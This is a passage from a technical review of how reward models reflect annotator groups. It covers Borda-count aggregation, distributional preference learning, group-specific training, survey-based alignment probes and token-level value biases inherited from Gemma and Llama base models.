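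A mixture of Bradley–Terry models does not itself follow the Bradley–Terry model, and this mismatch can reveal that the labels came from different groups. Suppose that half the labels come from people who score three replies 4, 2 and 0, and half from people who are indifferent. The best reply beats the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 69% of the time. A single set of scores that matched those two rates would predict that the best beats the worst 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%. A reward model cannot match all three rates, so its scores are a compromise that predicts about 65%, 65% and 78%. Those predictions fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so an investigator needs the labels to find evidence that there were two groups.

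*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot show whether people who like one reply also tend to like another, and argues for asking annotators to pick the best of three replies instead. For example, annotators might compare two similar spiritual replies and one secular reply. If half the annotators are religious and prefer both spiritual replies, and the other half put the secular reply first, every pair can split 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked the three at random. When asked for the best of three, the divided pool picks the secular reply 50% of the time and the random pool 33%.

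An even split can also hide whether annotators had any preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares anonymous two-way choices with two richer kinds of data: repeated choices by the same annotator and choices with an option to abstain. People with firm but opposite views will repeat their answers, while people who picked at random because they had to choose will match their earlier answers only half the time. The paper does not assume that every lasting disagreement reflects a difference in values.

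### Why the majority's favorite can lose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what pooling does. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed, a passing mood or random error.

They prove that standard training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with a randomly chosen reply:

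$$\mathrm{BC}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} P(x \succ y),$$

where $N$ is the number of replies and a reply's comparison with itself counts as ½. The reason lies in how the loss reaches its minimum. For each reply, the total number of wins that the scores predict must equal the number of wins in the data. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of replies, and a model free to give each reply any score.

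Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three replies, here called bold, mild and bland. The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each person values a reply.

| Share of annotators | Bold | Mild | Bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | **6** | **2.8** | **2** |
| **Borda count** | **0.57** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

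The bold reply has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. Yet the reward model ranks the mild reply first, because the mild reply beats the bland one 90% of the time. Without any comparisons involving the bland reply, the bold reply would have ranked first. The values a reward model appears to reflect therefore depend partly on which replies the annotators compared.

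This also undermines the formula for $p$, which requires the true rate $m$ for a pair. Scores fitted to this example put the mild reply about 0.15 ahead of the bold one, which implies that 46% of annotators prefer the bold reply, when in fact 60% do. An investigator who estimated $m$ from the scores would be off by 0.14 even if the developer had trained on unlimited data. The problem does not arise when each prompt has only two replies and the model can score each prompt separately. But a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt and may have to make similar compromises between prompts.

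The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of customers choose a reply that omits the grant and 20% choose one that mentions it, the second reply scores 1.39 lower. The gap would be the same whether the grant was mildly useful to the 20% or determined whether they could afford college.

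Annotators who understand the voting rule can exploit it. In the example with three replies, the 60% who love the bold reply could pretend to prefer the bland reply to the mild one. The mild reply's Borda count would fall to 0.40, and the bold reply would win. An investigator who assumed these labels were sincere would conclude that most of the pool disliked the mild reply.

### Keeping a spread of scores

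Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that keeps some of what pooling erases. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each reply, and predicts choices by

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right).$$

A reply that some people love and others hate should get a large $s$. The researchers summarize the effect of hidden context with $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies' means. The lower $r^2$ is, the more the labels depend on information the model isn't given.

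They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of comparisons, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The prompts in the two parts were so different that a model could infer from the prompt which instruction applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data using the opposite instruction. For the version with means and standard deviations, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the two combined. A second version, which spreads probability over ten possible scores, had lower values but the same pattern.

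The method detected that the labels followed conflicting criteria without any record of which label followed which. An ordinary reward model can't show this, but it is still far from identifying groups of people. The formula treats the two replies' scores as independent, so it does not record whether the people who liked one reply also liked another. A large spread could come from two opposed camps or from annotators answering at random, since random error is also a form of hidden context. The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 supplied half the labels, so it is unclear how well the method would detect the much smaller differences between demographic groups.

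### Models trained on one group's labels

Theory shows what pooling can erase, but not how much of a real group's influence reaches a trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training separate models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, nearly all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies on five qualities, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender. An uncensored chatbot wrote the replies and was sometimes told to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

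The researchers then estimated how each trait affected the ratings while holding the others fixed. The table lists the statistically significant effects. The last column converts each odds ratio into a percentage, assuming half of the comparison group agrees on the reply.

| Quality | Group | Compared with | Odds ratio | Would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypically biased | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |
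| Emotionally aware | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black | White | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive and open | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive and open | Black | White | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpful | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues tested 70 effects, so three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, but most of these seven pass it by a wide margin. The effects are small, however. Men and women differ by about 5 percentage points on toxicity, so an error of that size in the pooled rate could make an all-male pool look like an all-female one.

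Next, the researchers fine-tuned seven open language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from opposing groups and trained with DPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as present or absent. Its scores agreed with two human experts' scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies.

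On average across the seven models, training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about 5 replies in 100. Training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046, and training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers found no significant group differences in the quality a model was not trained on. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness.

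These results show that a group's ratings can measurably affect a model, but not that anyone could identify the group from the model's behavior. Ali and colleagues knew which ratings had gone into each model and never tried to infer them from its behavior. They also compared only pools drawn entirely from one group. If the effect is proportional to the group's share, raising the share of women from 50% to 70% would lower toxicity by just 0.007.

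An investigator who assumes that a model inherits its raters' average opinion can also guess the wrong group of raters. Conservative and Black participants rated replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Perhaps when raters find most replies acceptable, their ratings push the model less strongly towards the best ones.

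Technical choices affected the models as much as the raters' backgrounds did. Ali and colleagues tried several ways of combining ratings when raters disagreed and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with the original models.

| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
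| Picked one at random | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than majority voting. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority voting, it produces only one rating per reply, so having more training data is not the only reason for the gap. Majority voting may have done poorly because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why majority voting performed so similarly to picking a rating at random.

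Reducing the rating scale from five points to two made the reduction in toxicity 0.044 smaller, a slightly larger effect than the difference between using women's and men's ratings. An investigator who doesn't know how the developer processed the ratings cannot tell whether male raters, a cruder scale or majority voting made a model slightly more toxic than expected.

Majority voting is especially damaging to the formula for $p$. Suppose that groups A and B pick the warm reply 80% and 30% of the time, and that a large number of people judge every pair. The warm reply then wins the vote whenever A supplies more than 40% of the labels. A pool that is 45% A and one that is 95% A produce the same majority label, so even an investigator who knows the groups' exact rates can't tell them apart. With only three judges per pair, some information survives. If 60% of individual choices favor the warm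 reply, it wins about 65% of the votes, and an investigator who knows the number of judges can recover the 60% from the 65%.

### Adding bias in measured doses

Ali and colleagues compared pools at the two extremes. To estimate a group's share, an investigator also needs to know how a model changes as the share increases. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *From Constitutions to Control*, although they aimed to prevent bias, not trace its source. They had a chatbot recommend one of two jobs to a person described in the prompt. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

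The original labels came from the chatbots themselves, which chose between the two recommendations according to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Between 52% and 58% of these labels matched the gender stereotype. The researchers then took each label that did not match and flipped it with probability $q$, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If the initial share is $b$, the new share is

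$$m = q + (1-q)b.$$

This is the mixture equation again, with $a = 1$. Flipping the labels has the same effect as adding a group that always follows the stereotype and supplies a share $q$ of the labels. If 55% of labels follow the stereotype at first, $q = 0.4$ raises that to 73%.

The researchers fine-tuned five existing reward models on 400 preference pairs at each dose. They used each reward model to select the better reply in 2,000 new cases, then trained chatbots on those replies. As the dose increased, the chatbots made substantially more stereotypical job recommendations. When recommending films, they also became more likely to choose ones men had rated more highly for people with men's names, and ones women had rated more highly for people with women's names, although none of the biased labels concerned films.

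Gaebler and colleagues found that bias spreads to a new subject, while Ali and colleagues found no spillover between toxicity and emotional awareness. The two results are compatible because recommending jobs by gender and recommending films by gender draw on the same stereotype, whereas toxicity and emotional awareness are different qualities. Because bias can spread, an investigator may be able to detect it without knowing what the annotators labelled, but finding it in film recommendations does not mean that anyone expressed it about films.

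To estimate $q$ from a model's behavior, an investigator would need a steady response to the dose. But the conditions here were unusually favorable, because the bias was consistent, it concerned a single narrow task, and the researchers knew exactly what the labels looked like without it. Differences between real groups of annotators are weaker and mixed in with everything else that affects their choices. The bias also came from a random-number generator applied to an AI's labels, and nothing in the finished models would distinguish that from a pool of people with traditional views about men's and women's work.

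The experiment also included a different kind of reward model that scores each reply on 89 written criteria and adds up the weighted results. One criterion covers treating people differently because of their demographic traits, but none specifies which group benefits. Chatbots trained with this reward model changed little as the share of labels following the stereotype rose, even when it reached 100%. The annotator pool's bias could barely affect the scores, so finding no trace of it there would not show that the labels were unbiased.

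## Probing reward models with opinion surveys

An investigator who has a trained reward model but none of its training labels has to learn what it favors by scoring her own inputs. Opinion polls are a convenient source of inputs because they cover contested topics, and pollsters have already recorded how people of different ages, incomes and religions answered. If a model's scores match one group's answers especially well, the investigator still has to check whether the match is real and whether it has anything to do with the annotators.

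### From survey answers to an alignment score

The method began with *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which studied ordinary language models. The researchers built a test called OpinionQA, which combines 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. They showed each model a question with lettered answers and recorded the probability that its next word would be "A", "B" and so on.

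A reward model outputs scores instead of probabilities, so Elle adapted the method, using 493 of the questions. One asks whether it will be good or bad for the country if racial minorities make up most of the population by 2050. The reward model receives the question, the list of possible answers and one answer as the response, such as "A very good thing". It scores each possible answer in this way, apart from any option to refuse. A softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

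$$D_M(c) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Here $r(q,c)$ is the score of answer $c$ to question $q$. With only two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The next step is to compare these shares with the shares of a group that chose each answer. For ordered answers, both studies used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step costs 0.1, and moving them by two steps costs 0.2. A model that favors "a fair amount" therefore counts as closer to a group that chose "a great deal" than a model that favors "not at all". With $N$ possible answers, the distance can't exceed $N-1$, so the alignment score for a set of questions $Q$ is

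$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_M(q), D_G(q))}{N-1}\right),$$

where $D_G$ is the group's distribution and 1 means a perfect match. For PRISM, where the options have no natural order, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores order.

Suppose a reward model scores a question's three ordered answers 2, 1 and 0. A softmax converts these scores to shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In one group, 50% of people chose the first answer, 30% the second and 20% the third. To match the model's shares to the group's, we move 0.165 from the first answer to the second and 0.110 from the second to the third, for a distance of 0.275 and an alignment of $1 - 0.275/2 \approx 0.86$. For a group that split evenly between the three answers, the distance is 0.575 and the alignment is 0.71, so the model seems to resemble the first group more.

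### How the size of the rewards changes the match

Multiplying all three rewards by 0.1 leaves the model's ranking of the answers unchanged but reverses its ranking of the groups.

| Rewards | Shares after softmax | Alignment with the 50–30–20 group | Alignment with the evenly split group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
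| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.301, 0.332, 0.367 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The last row is a model with the opposite preferences, and it also matches the evenly split group best. As the gaps between rewards shrink towards zero, the alignment on each question approaches

$$1 - \frac{W(\text{uniform}, D_G)}{N-1}.$$

This expression contains no rewards. It ranks groups by how evenly their own answers are spread, whatever the model prefers.

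The Bradley–Terry loss makes the size of a reward gap meaningful, but stopping training early or using noisier labels can shrink the gaps without changing the order of the answers. A developer can also compensate for smaller rewards by lowering the penalty strength $\tau$ when training the chatbot. Dividing both the rewards and $\tau$ by ten leaves the ideal chatbot unchanged. Two reward models that would produce the same chatbot can therefore seem to resemble different groups.

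Santurkar and colleagues found the opposite problem with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, which made it a poor match for any group whose members disagree. When the researchers exaggerated each group's most common answers in the same way, the model matched the most common views of liberals and moderates on contentious topics.

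### Which groups the reward models matched

Elle's seven reward models all date from 2023. On PRISM, their alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models to 0.732 for Beaver. The choice of model affected the score far more than the demographic group. Some of the spread between models may come from differences in the size of their rewards, not in their preferences.

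Elle therefore puts more weight on the ranking of groups by how closely each model matched them. If the models' preferences were unrelated, every group would have about the same average rank. A Friedman test rejected the hypothesis of equal ranks for OpinionQA, with a statistic of 295.7 ($p < 0.001$). The paper gives nearly the same statistic for PRISM, 295.73, so one of the two may be a copying error.

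Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two models rank the groups, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation across the 60 OpinionQA groups averaged 0.67 over all pairs of models, but it varied widely from trait to trait.

| Trait | Average rank correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Marital status | 0.79 |
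| Political ideology | 0.69 |
| Religion | 0.67 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Religious attendance | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

Region and education are among the traits on which the models agreed least, although Southerners with less formal education were their best match overall. The models agreed much more on income, and people earning under $30,000 were among the best-matched groups. For traits with only two groups, the correlation shows how the seven models split. Six matched one sex better and one matched the other, while the split on citizenship was five to two.

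Elle defends the use of ranks by arguing that any two reward models that rank replies identically will have the same effect on a chatbot. This is true if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several replies, but not in the usual reinforcement learning, where a larger gap between rewards makes the chatbot choose the favored reply more often. Ranking the groups also doesn't remove the problem of scale, since rescaling the rewards reversed the order of the two groups in the example.

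### Groups with evenly spread answers

The preference for evenly split groups also occurs in practice. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 language models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and income. The models tended to pick the answer labelled A, so the researchers repeated each question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. After this adjustment, base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options, whatever the question.

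Models with further training varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the American population's. Even GPT-4, which matched the population best, was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. As a result, the models seemed most "aligned" with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. The most evenly spread answers came from the poorest of the income groups, moderates among the political groups, and Protestants and Catholics among the religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models matched these groups best, and suggested that the models were imitating similar pools of internet writers. The spread of the groups' answers explains the match without any assumption about who wrote the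 training text.

Elle's results fit this explanation well. The best-matched groups included people on low incomes and people who gave their political party as "Other", while people with more extreme political views ranked lower. The explanation could also account for why the models agreed with each other. If their rewards were close together, they would all rank the groups by how evenly each group's answers were spread, even if the models had no values in common.

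Elle did not compare the reward models with an evenly split baseline, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from evenly spread answers. The bias towards the letter A should matter less here, because a reward model scores the text of an answer instead of choosing a letter. But evenly spread answers are a problem for any model that gives the different answers similar rewards.

### Who labelled the training data

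If the resemblance to less educated Southerners is real and came from the annotators, we would expect the seven models to have learned from similar people, but their training data came from very different sources.

Two of the models relied heavily on GPT-4's judgments. SourcePulse's *UltraFeedback by OpenBMB* describes the GPT-4 ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset. UltraRM's developers combined that dataset with an equally large sample from other datasets, including Anthropic's human comparisons. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, describes a project built on Nectar, a collection of replies that GPT-4 ranked.

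A third model, llm-blender's *PairRM* (2023), learned partly from GPT-4. Its listed training data include UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, and four collections of human choices. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, trained its DeBERTa model on the same synthetic dataset and on human comparisons of summaries and answers to questions.

The larger Pythia model was trained on yet another mixture of data. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists the project's own data in English, Spanish, German and French, along with several other datasets, including HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which one ending to a passage is simply correct. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model* lists only PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that combines human and AI annotation, at least in its later version.

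At least three of the seven models therefore learned from GPT-4's judgments, and volunteers working in four languages helped train another. Less educated Southerners are unlikely to have dominated all these pools. Several models did share some human-labelled datasets, so a common group of annotators could have contributed to the pattern. But the models may also have inherited similar leanings from their base models, or the pattern may have come from the evenness of the groups' answers.

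Santurkar and colleagues had at least some public information about the annotators. Two of OpenAI's models trained with feedback most closely matched liberal, well-educated and high-income people, while its base models most closely matched moderates and people with low incomes. OpenAI had reported that the annotators for an earlier project, InstructGPT, were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. Almost none were 65 or older, an age group that the models matched poorly.

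Santurkar and colleagues did not conclude that this apparent recovery of an annotator pool was real, because the data and workers behind OpenAI's released models were not public. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later pointed out that people aged 65 and over had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, so a model with nearly even answers would match them poorly whoever had labelled its data. They also suggested that the shift towards liberal and wealthy groups could be an artifact of the order and lettering of the answer options.

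Survey respondents and annotators also answer different questions. Respondents give their own opinions, while annotators choose the reply they want from a chatbot. Someone who thinks a more diverse population is "a very good thing" may still want the chatbot to stay neutral. Annotators who compare summaries have little chance to express a view on demographic change at all. Survey answers are an unfamiliar kind of text for a reward model trained on such labels, and its scores may reflect length or tone more than opinion.

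### Stereotypes

Elle also tested the models for stereotypes. These tests avoid the problem of scale because they use only the highest-scoring answer, which stays the same if you multiply all the rewards by a positive constant.

The first test, BBQ, contains questions about people from different groups. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown." In another version, the Christian confesses, so he is the right answer. UltraRM, Starling and PairRM did best. Beaver never gave its highest score to the "unknown" answer, while the smaller Pythia model strongly favored it.

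In the second test, StereoSet, the model scores a stereotypical sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and one unrelated to the context. UltraRM and PairRM preferred the stereotypes, even though they had done well on BBQ. Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia chose the unrelated sentence about as often as each of the other two, so Elle suspects that smaller models may not understand the text well enough to show a stereotype.

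An investigator who saw only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about UltraRM. The models that agreed about demographic groups also disagreed sharply about stereotypes, so their agreement may not reflect shared values.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Recovering a group's share of the labels requires knowing how that group would have chosen. One shortcut is to ask the model to answer as a member of the group. Elle tried three ways: adding a short self-description, telling the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, and adding an earlier survey question with the group's answer.

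None of the three prompts worked reliably. The changes in alignment were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.086 for the self-description, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the earlier question. Most models matched the target groups better without the prompts. On StereoSet, the prompts made Beaver and PairRM more likely to favor stereotypes and DeBERTa less likely. An investigator therefore needs to collect each group's choices from real people.

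### Results that depend on how the question is asked

Small changes to a survey can also alter a model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five language models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion polls. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. An investigator could therefore mistake an effect of the survey's format for a difference between countries.

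Whether a survey includes a neutral option can matter even more. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they made the model choose a side. When they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it in every comparison. This is a particular concern for reward models because they cannot abstain. Unless two answers tie exactly, one scores higher, even if the difference is trivial.

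Results on one topic may not carry over to others. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer as people from different countries, then used the answers to group the countries by six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance, both for the models and in the human data. Likewise, two of the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues found to be generally liberal matched conservatives on religion. Reporting only the best-matching group can hide such differences, which matter especially to anyone investigating the annotators' religion.

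### A better survey probe

Survey probes still have the advantage of comparing every model with the same human answers, and using hundreds of questions can average out wording quirks that affect only a few. Reward models also avoid some of the difficulties of surveying chatbots, since they score every answer the investigator gives them and cannot refuse.

Reward models may also be less sensitive to format. Elle took one question, about whether robots or computers will take over the respondent's type of work, and varied how the answers appeared, their order and the surrounding text. Across 265 combinations of model and format, a statistical test found no significant difference in how the answers ranked by reward. One question isn't enough to show that the whole survey is robust, but repeating the check on all 493 questions would take little compute.

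Khan and colleagues say that their findings do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers commit to a method before seeing the results and then try to make it fail. Part of the instability also comes from poor question formats. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had language models predict how groups of people had answered the World Values Survey. When asked for a distribution of answers, the models that could produce a valid one had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.037 to 0.046 from the real distribution. When asked for a single answer, their divergence was 0.23 to 0.38. This tests how well models predict groups' answers rather than the models' own preferences, but it shows how much the form of a question can matter.

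Researchers can also correct for models' tendency to give middling answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that language models gave similar, middling answers for every country, so it proposed a measure that accounts for both how close a model's answers are to a country's real values and how far they are from the global average. For reward models, the simplest equivalent is to report how well an evenly split set of answers would match each group. A group's alignment score is informative only if it differs clearly from that baseline.

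A probe based on ranks can avoid the problem of scale. The investigator picks two answers to each question, one relatively more popular with group A and the other with group B, and counts how often the reward model scores A's answer higher. In the worked example, the 50–30–20 group chose the first answer more often than the evenly split group did, and the third less often. The model scores the first answer above the third whether its rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or a tenth of that, so the probe matches it to the 50–30–20 group in both cases. The probe matches the model with the opposite preferences to the evenly split group.

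A model with no leaning should favor each group's opinions on about half of the 493 questions, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points if the questions are independent. Many poll questions overlap, so the true uncertainty would be larger. A result of 60% for A would still be good evidence that the model leans towards A's opinions, if it held up when the investigator changed the wording and the order of the answers.

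Even then, she would not know where the leaning came from. To attribute it to the annotators, she would need to show that training on their labels had moved the model towards A, for example by comparing models built on the same base model but trained on labels from different pools.

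## Probing with single words, and separating the base model's values

A survey probe covers only the questions and answers a pollster thought to include. When replies are short enough, an investigator can score every possible one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for single-token replies in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes, usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2.

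### Scoring every token

The researchers call their method exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave a reward model each token in turn as the reply, and sorted the tokens by score. The top and bottom of the list show which one-token replies the model rewards most and least, so the researchers don't have to guess in advance which values might matter. Average scores ranged from about −30 in one model to 17 in another, so they mostly compared the order of the tokens.

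The search covered ten high-scoring open models from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Two models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE" and also scored "wonder" and "hope" highly. The Llama-based one ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

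The lowest-ranked tokens also differed, and were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues took the violent words as a sign that training had stressed harmlessness, and the code as a sign that it had stressed helpfulness. But as the researchers noted a year later, the developer had trained both models on the same preference data, so a difference in the labels can't explain the contrast.

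Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suggest that these words may appear mostly in hateful replies, which annotators reject, so the model learns to give the words themselves low scores. An investigator might therefore conclude that the annotators were prejudiced when the scores could reflect their rejection of hateful text.

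The models' rankings were also compared with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of subjects from Wikipedia. On average, a reward model and the website's users put a random pair of subjects in the same order about 65% of the time, while two reward models agreed about 78% of the time. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th out of some 7,500 subjects, but the term's average rank across the models was 6,591. These users may not be typical of people in general, and they weren't the models' annotators, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the models learned their own labels correctly.

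The EloEverything results also show why a single top answer is weak evidence about annotators. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, but "Sports bra" came first in another and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in yet another.

Testing every longer reply is impractical, since Gemma's token list alone allows about 65 billion two-token combinations. Christian and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. In the one model they searched this way, it found high-scoring replies similar to the single-token ones, including "LIFE" and "LOVE" surrounded by stray formatting marks.

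### Framing and familiar words

Asking for the worst thing ever only partly reversed the list. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "sonder", a rare word for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. Part of the score therefore reflects whether a token is a suitable answer at all, rather than how much the model values what it names.

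The wording of the question also affected how much scores varied with sentiment. In eight of the ten models, asking for the greatest thing produced more variation with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Asking for the worst thing reversed this pattern on average, though only five models showed the reversal. An investigator who asks only about the best thing may therefore learn little about which bad things a model distinguishes between.

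Common English words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be common, so the researchers adjusted for sentiment. The effect then appeared in two, five and eight models respectively. Annotators have no obvious reason to reward a word for being common, but a base model learns to predict common words more often. Christian and colleagues suspected that this tendency had carried over to the reward models.

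Reward models with the same base ranked tokens more alike, which was some further evidence of inheritance. But models close together on RewardBench also ranked tokens alike, and once the researchers accounted for this, the base model's separate contribution was small and not statistically significant. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had given a stronger hint of inheritance, reporting that reward models agreed much less on unfamiliar text if their base models had started pretraining from different random seeds.

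### "Love" and "freedom"

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers the "Big Two" dimensions of agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "family"). The other, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Comparing the typical rank of many words averages out oddities like "Sports bra".

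The researchers used the same ten reward models and 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "in the world" instead of "ever". For each model and prompt, they found the median rank of the words in each category.

Given a prompt for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The averages for the two bases were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the ranks form two bell curves of equal width, a random draw from the higher curve beats one from the lower about 61% of the time.

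The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a chatbot learns to maximize the reward. On average, the top ten tokens contained five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

Results for the moral foundations were less consistent. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which suggests that they may score these words higher whatever the question. Without the negative prompts, an investigator could easily have mistaken this for respect for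 authority.

Ten models is a small sample, even with 54 similar prompts. Model size could also have contributed to the pattern, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. Differences between developers are an unlikely explanation, because the developers of all four Gemma-based models had also built Llama-based ones.

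The difference between Gemma and Llama was present before anyone trained a reward model, so these results could mislead someone looking for traces of annotators. The Big Two list builds on research showing that recommendation letters describe women in more communal terms than men. An investigator who knew this research might take a high score for "love" as a sign that mostly women had labelled the data.

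### Treating the difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues measured how likely the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were to answer with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama again favored agency, and Gemma again favored communion. The pattern appeared in the versions tuned to follow instructions, which developers usually use to build reward models, and in the versions that had only learned to predict text.

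The researchers also looked for the largest differences between the two models without choosing a word list first. For this they used the formula behind DPO, which calculates a reward from a chatbot's probabilities before and after training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) applies it to a chatbot and its own starting point, but it also works for two unrelated models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, as long as both give some probability to every token. For any prompt, the log-ratio

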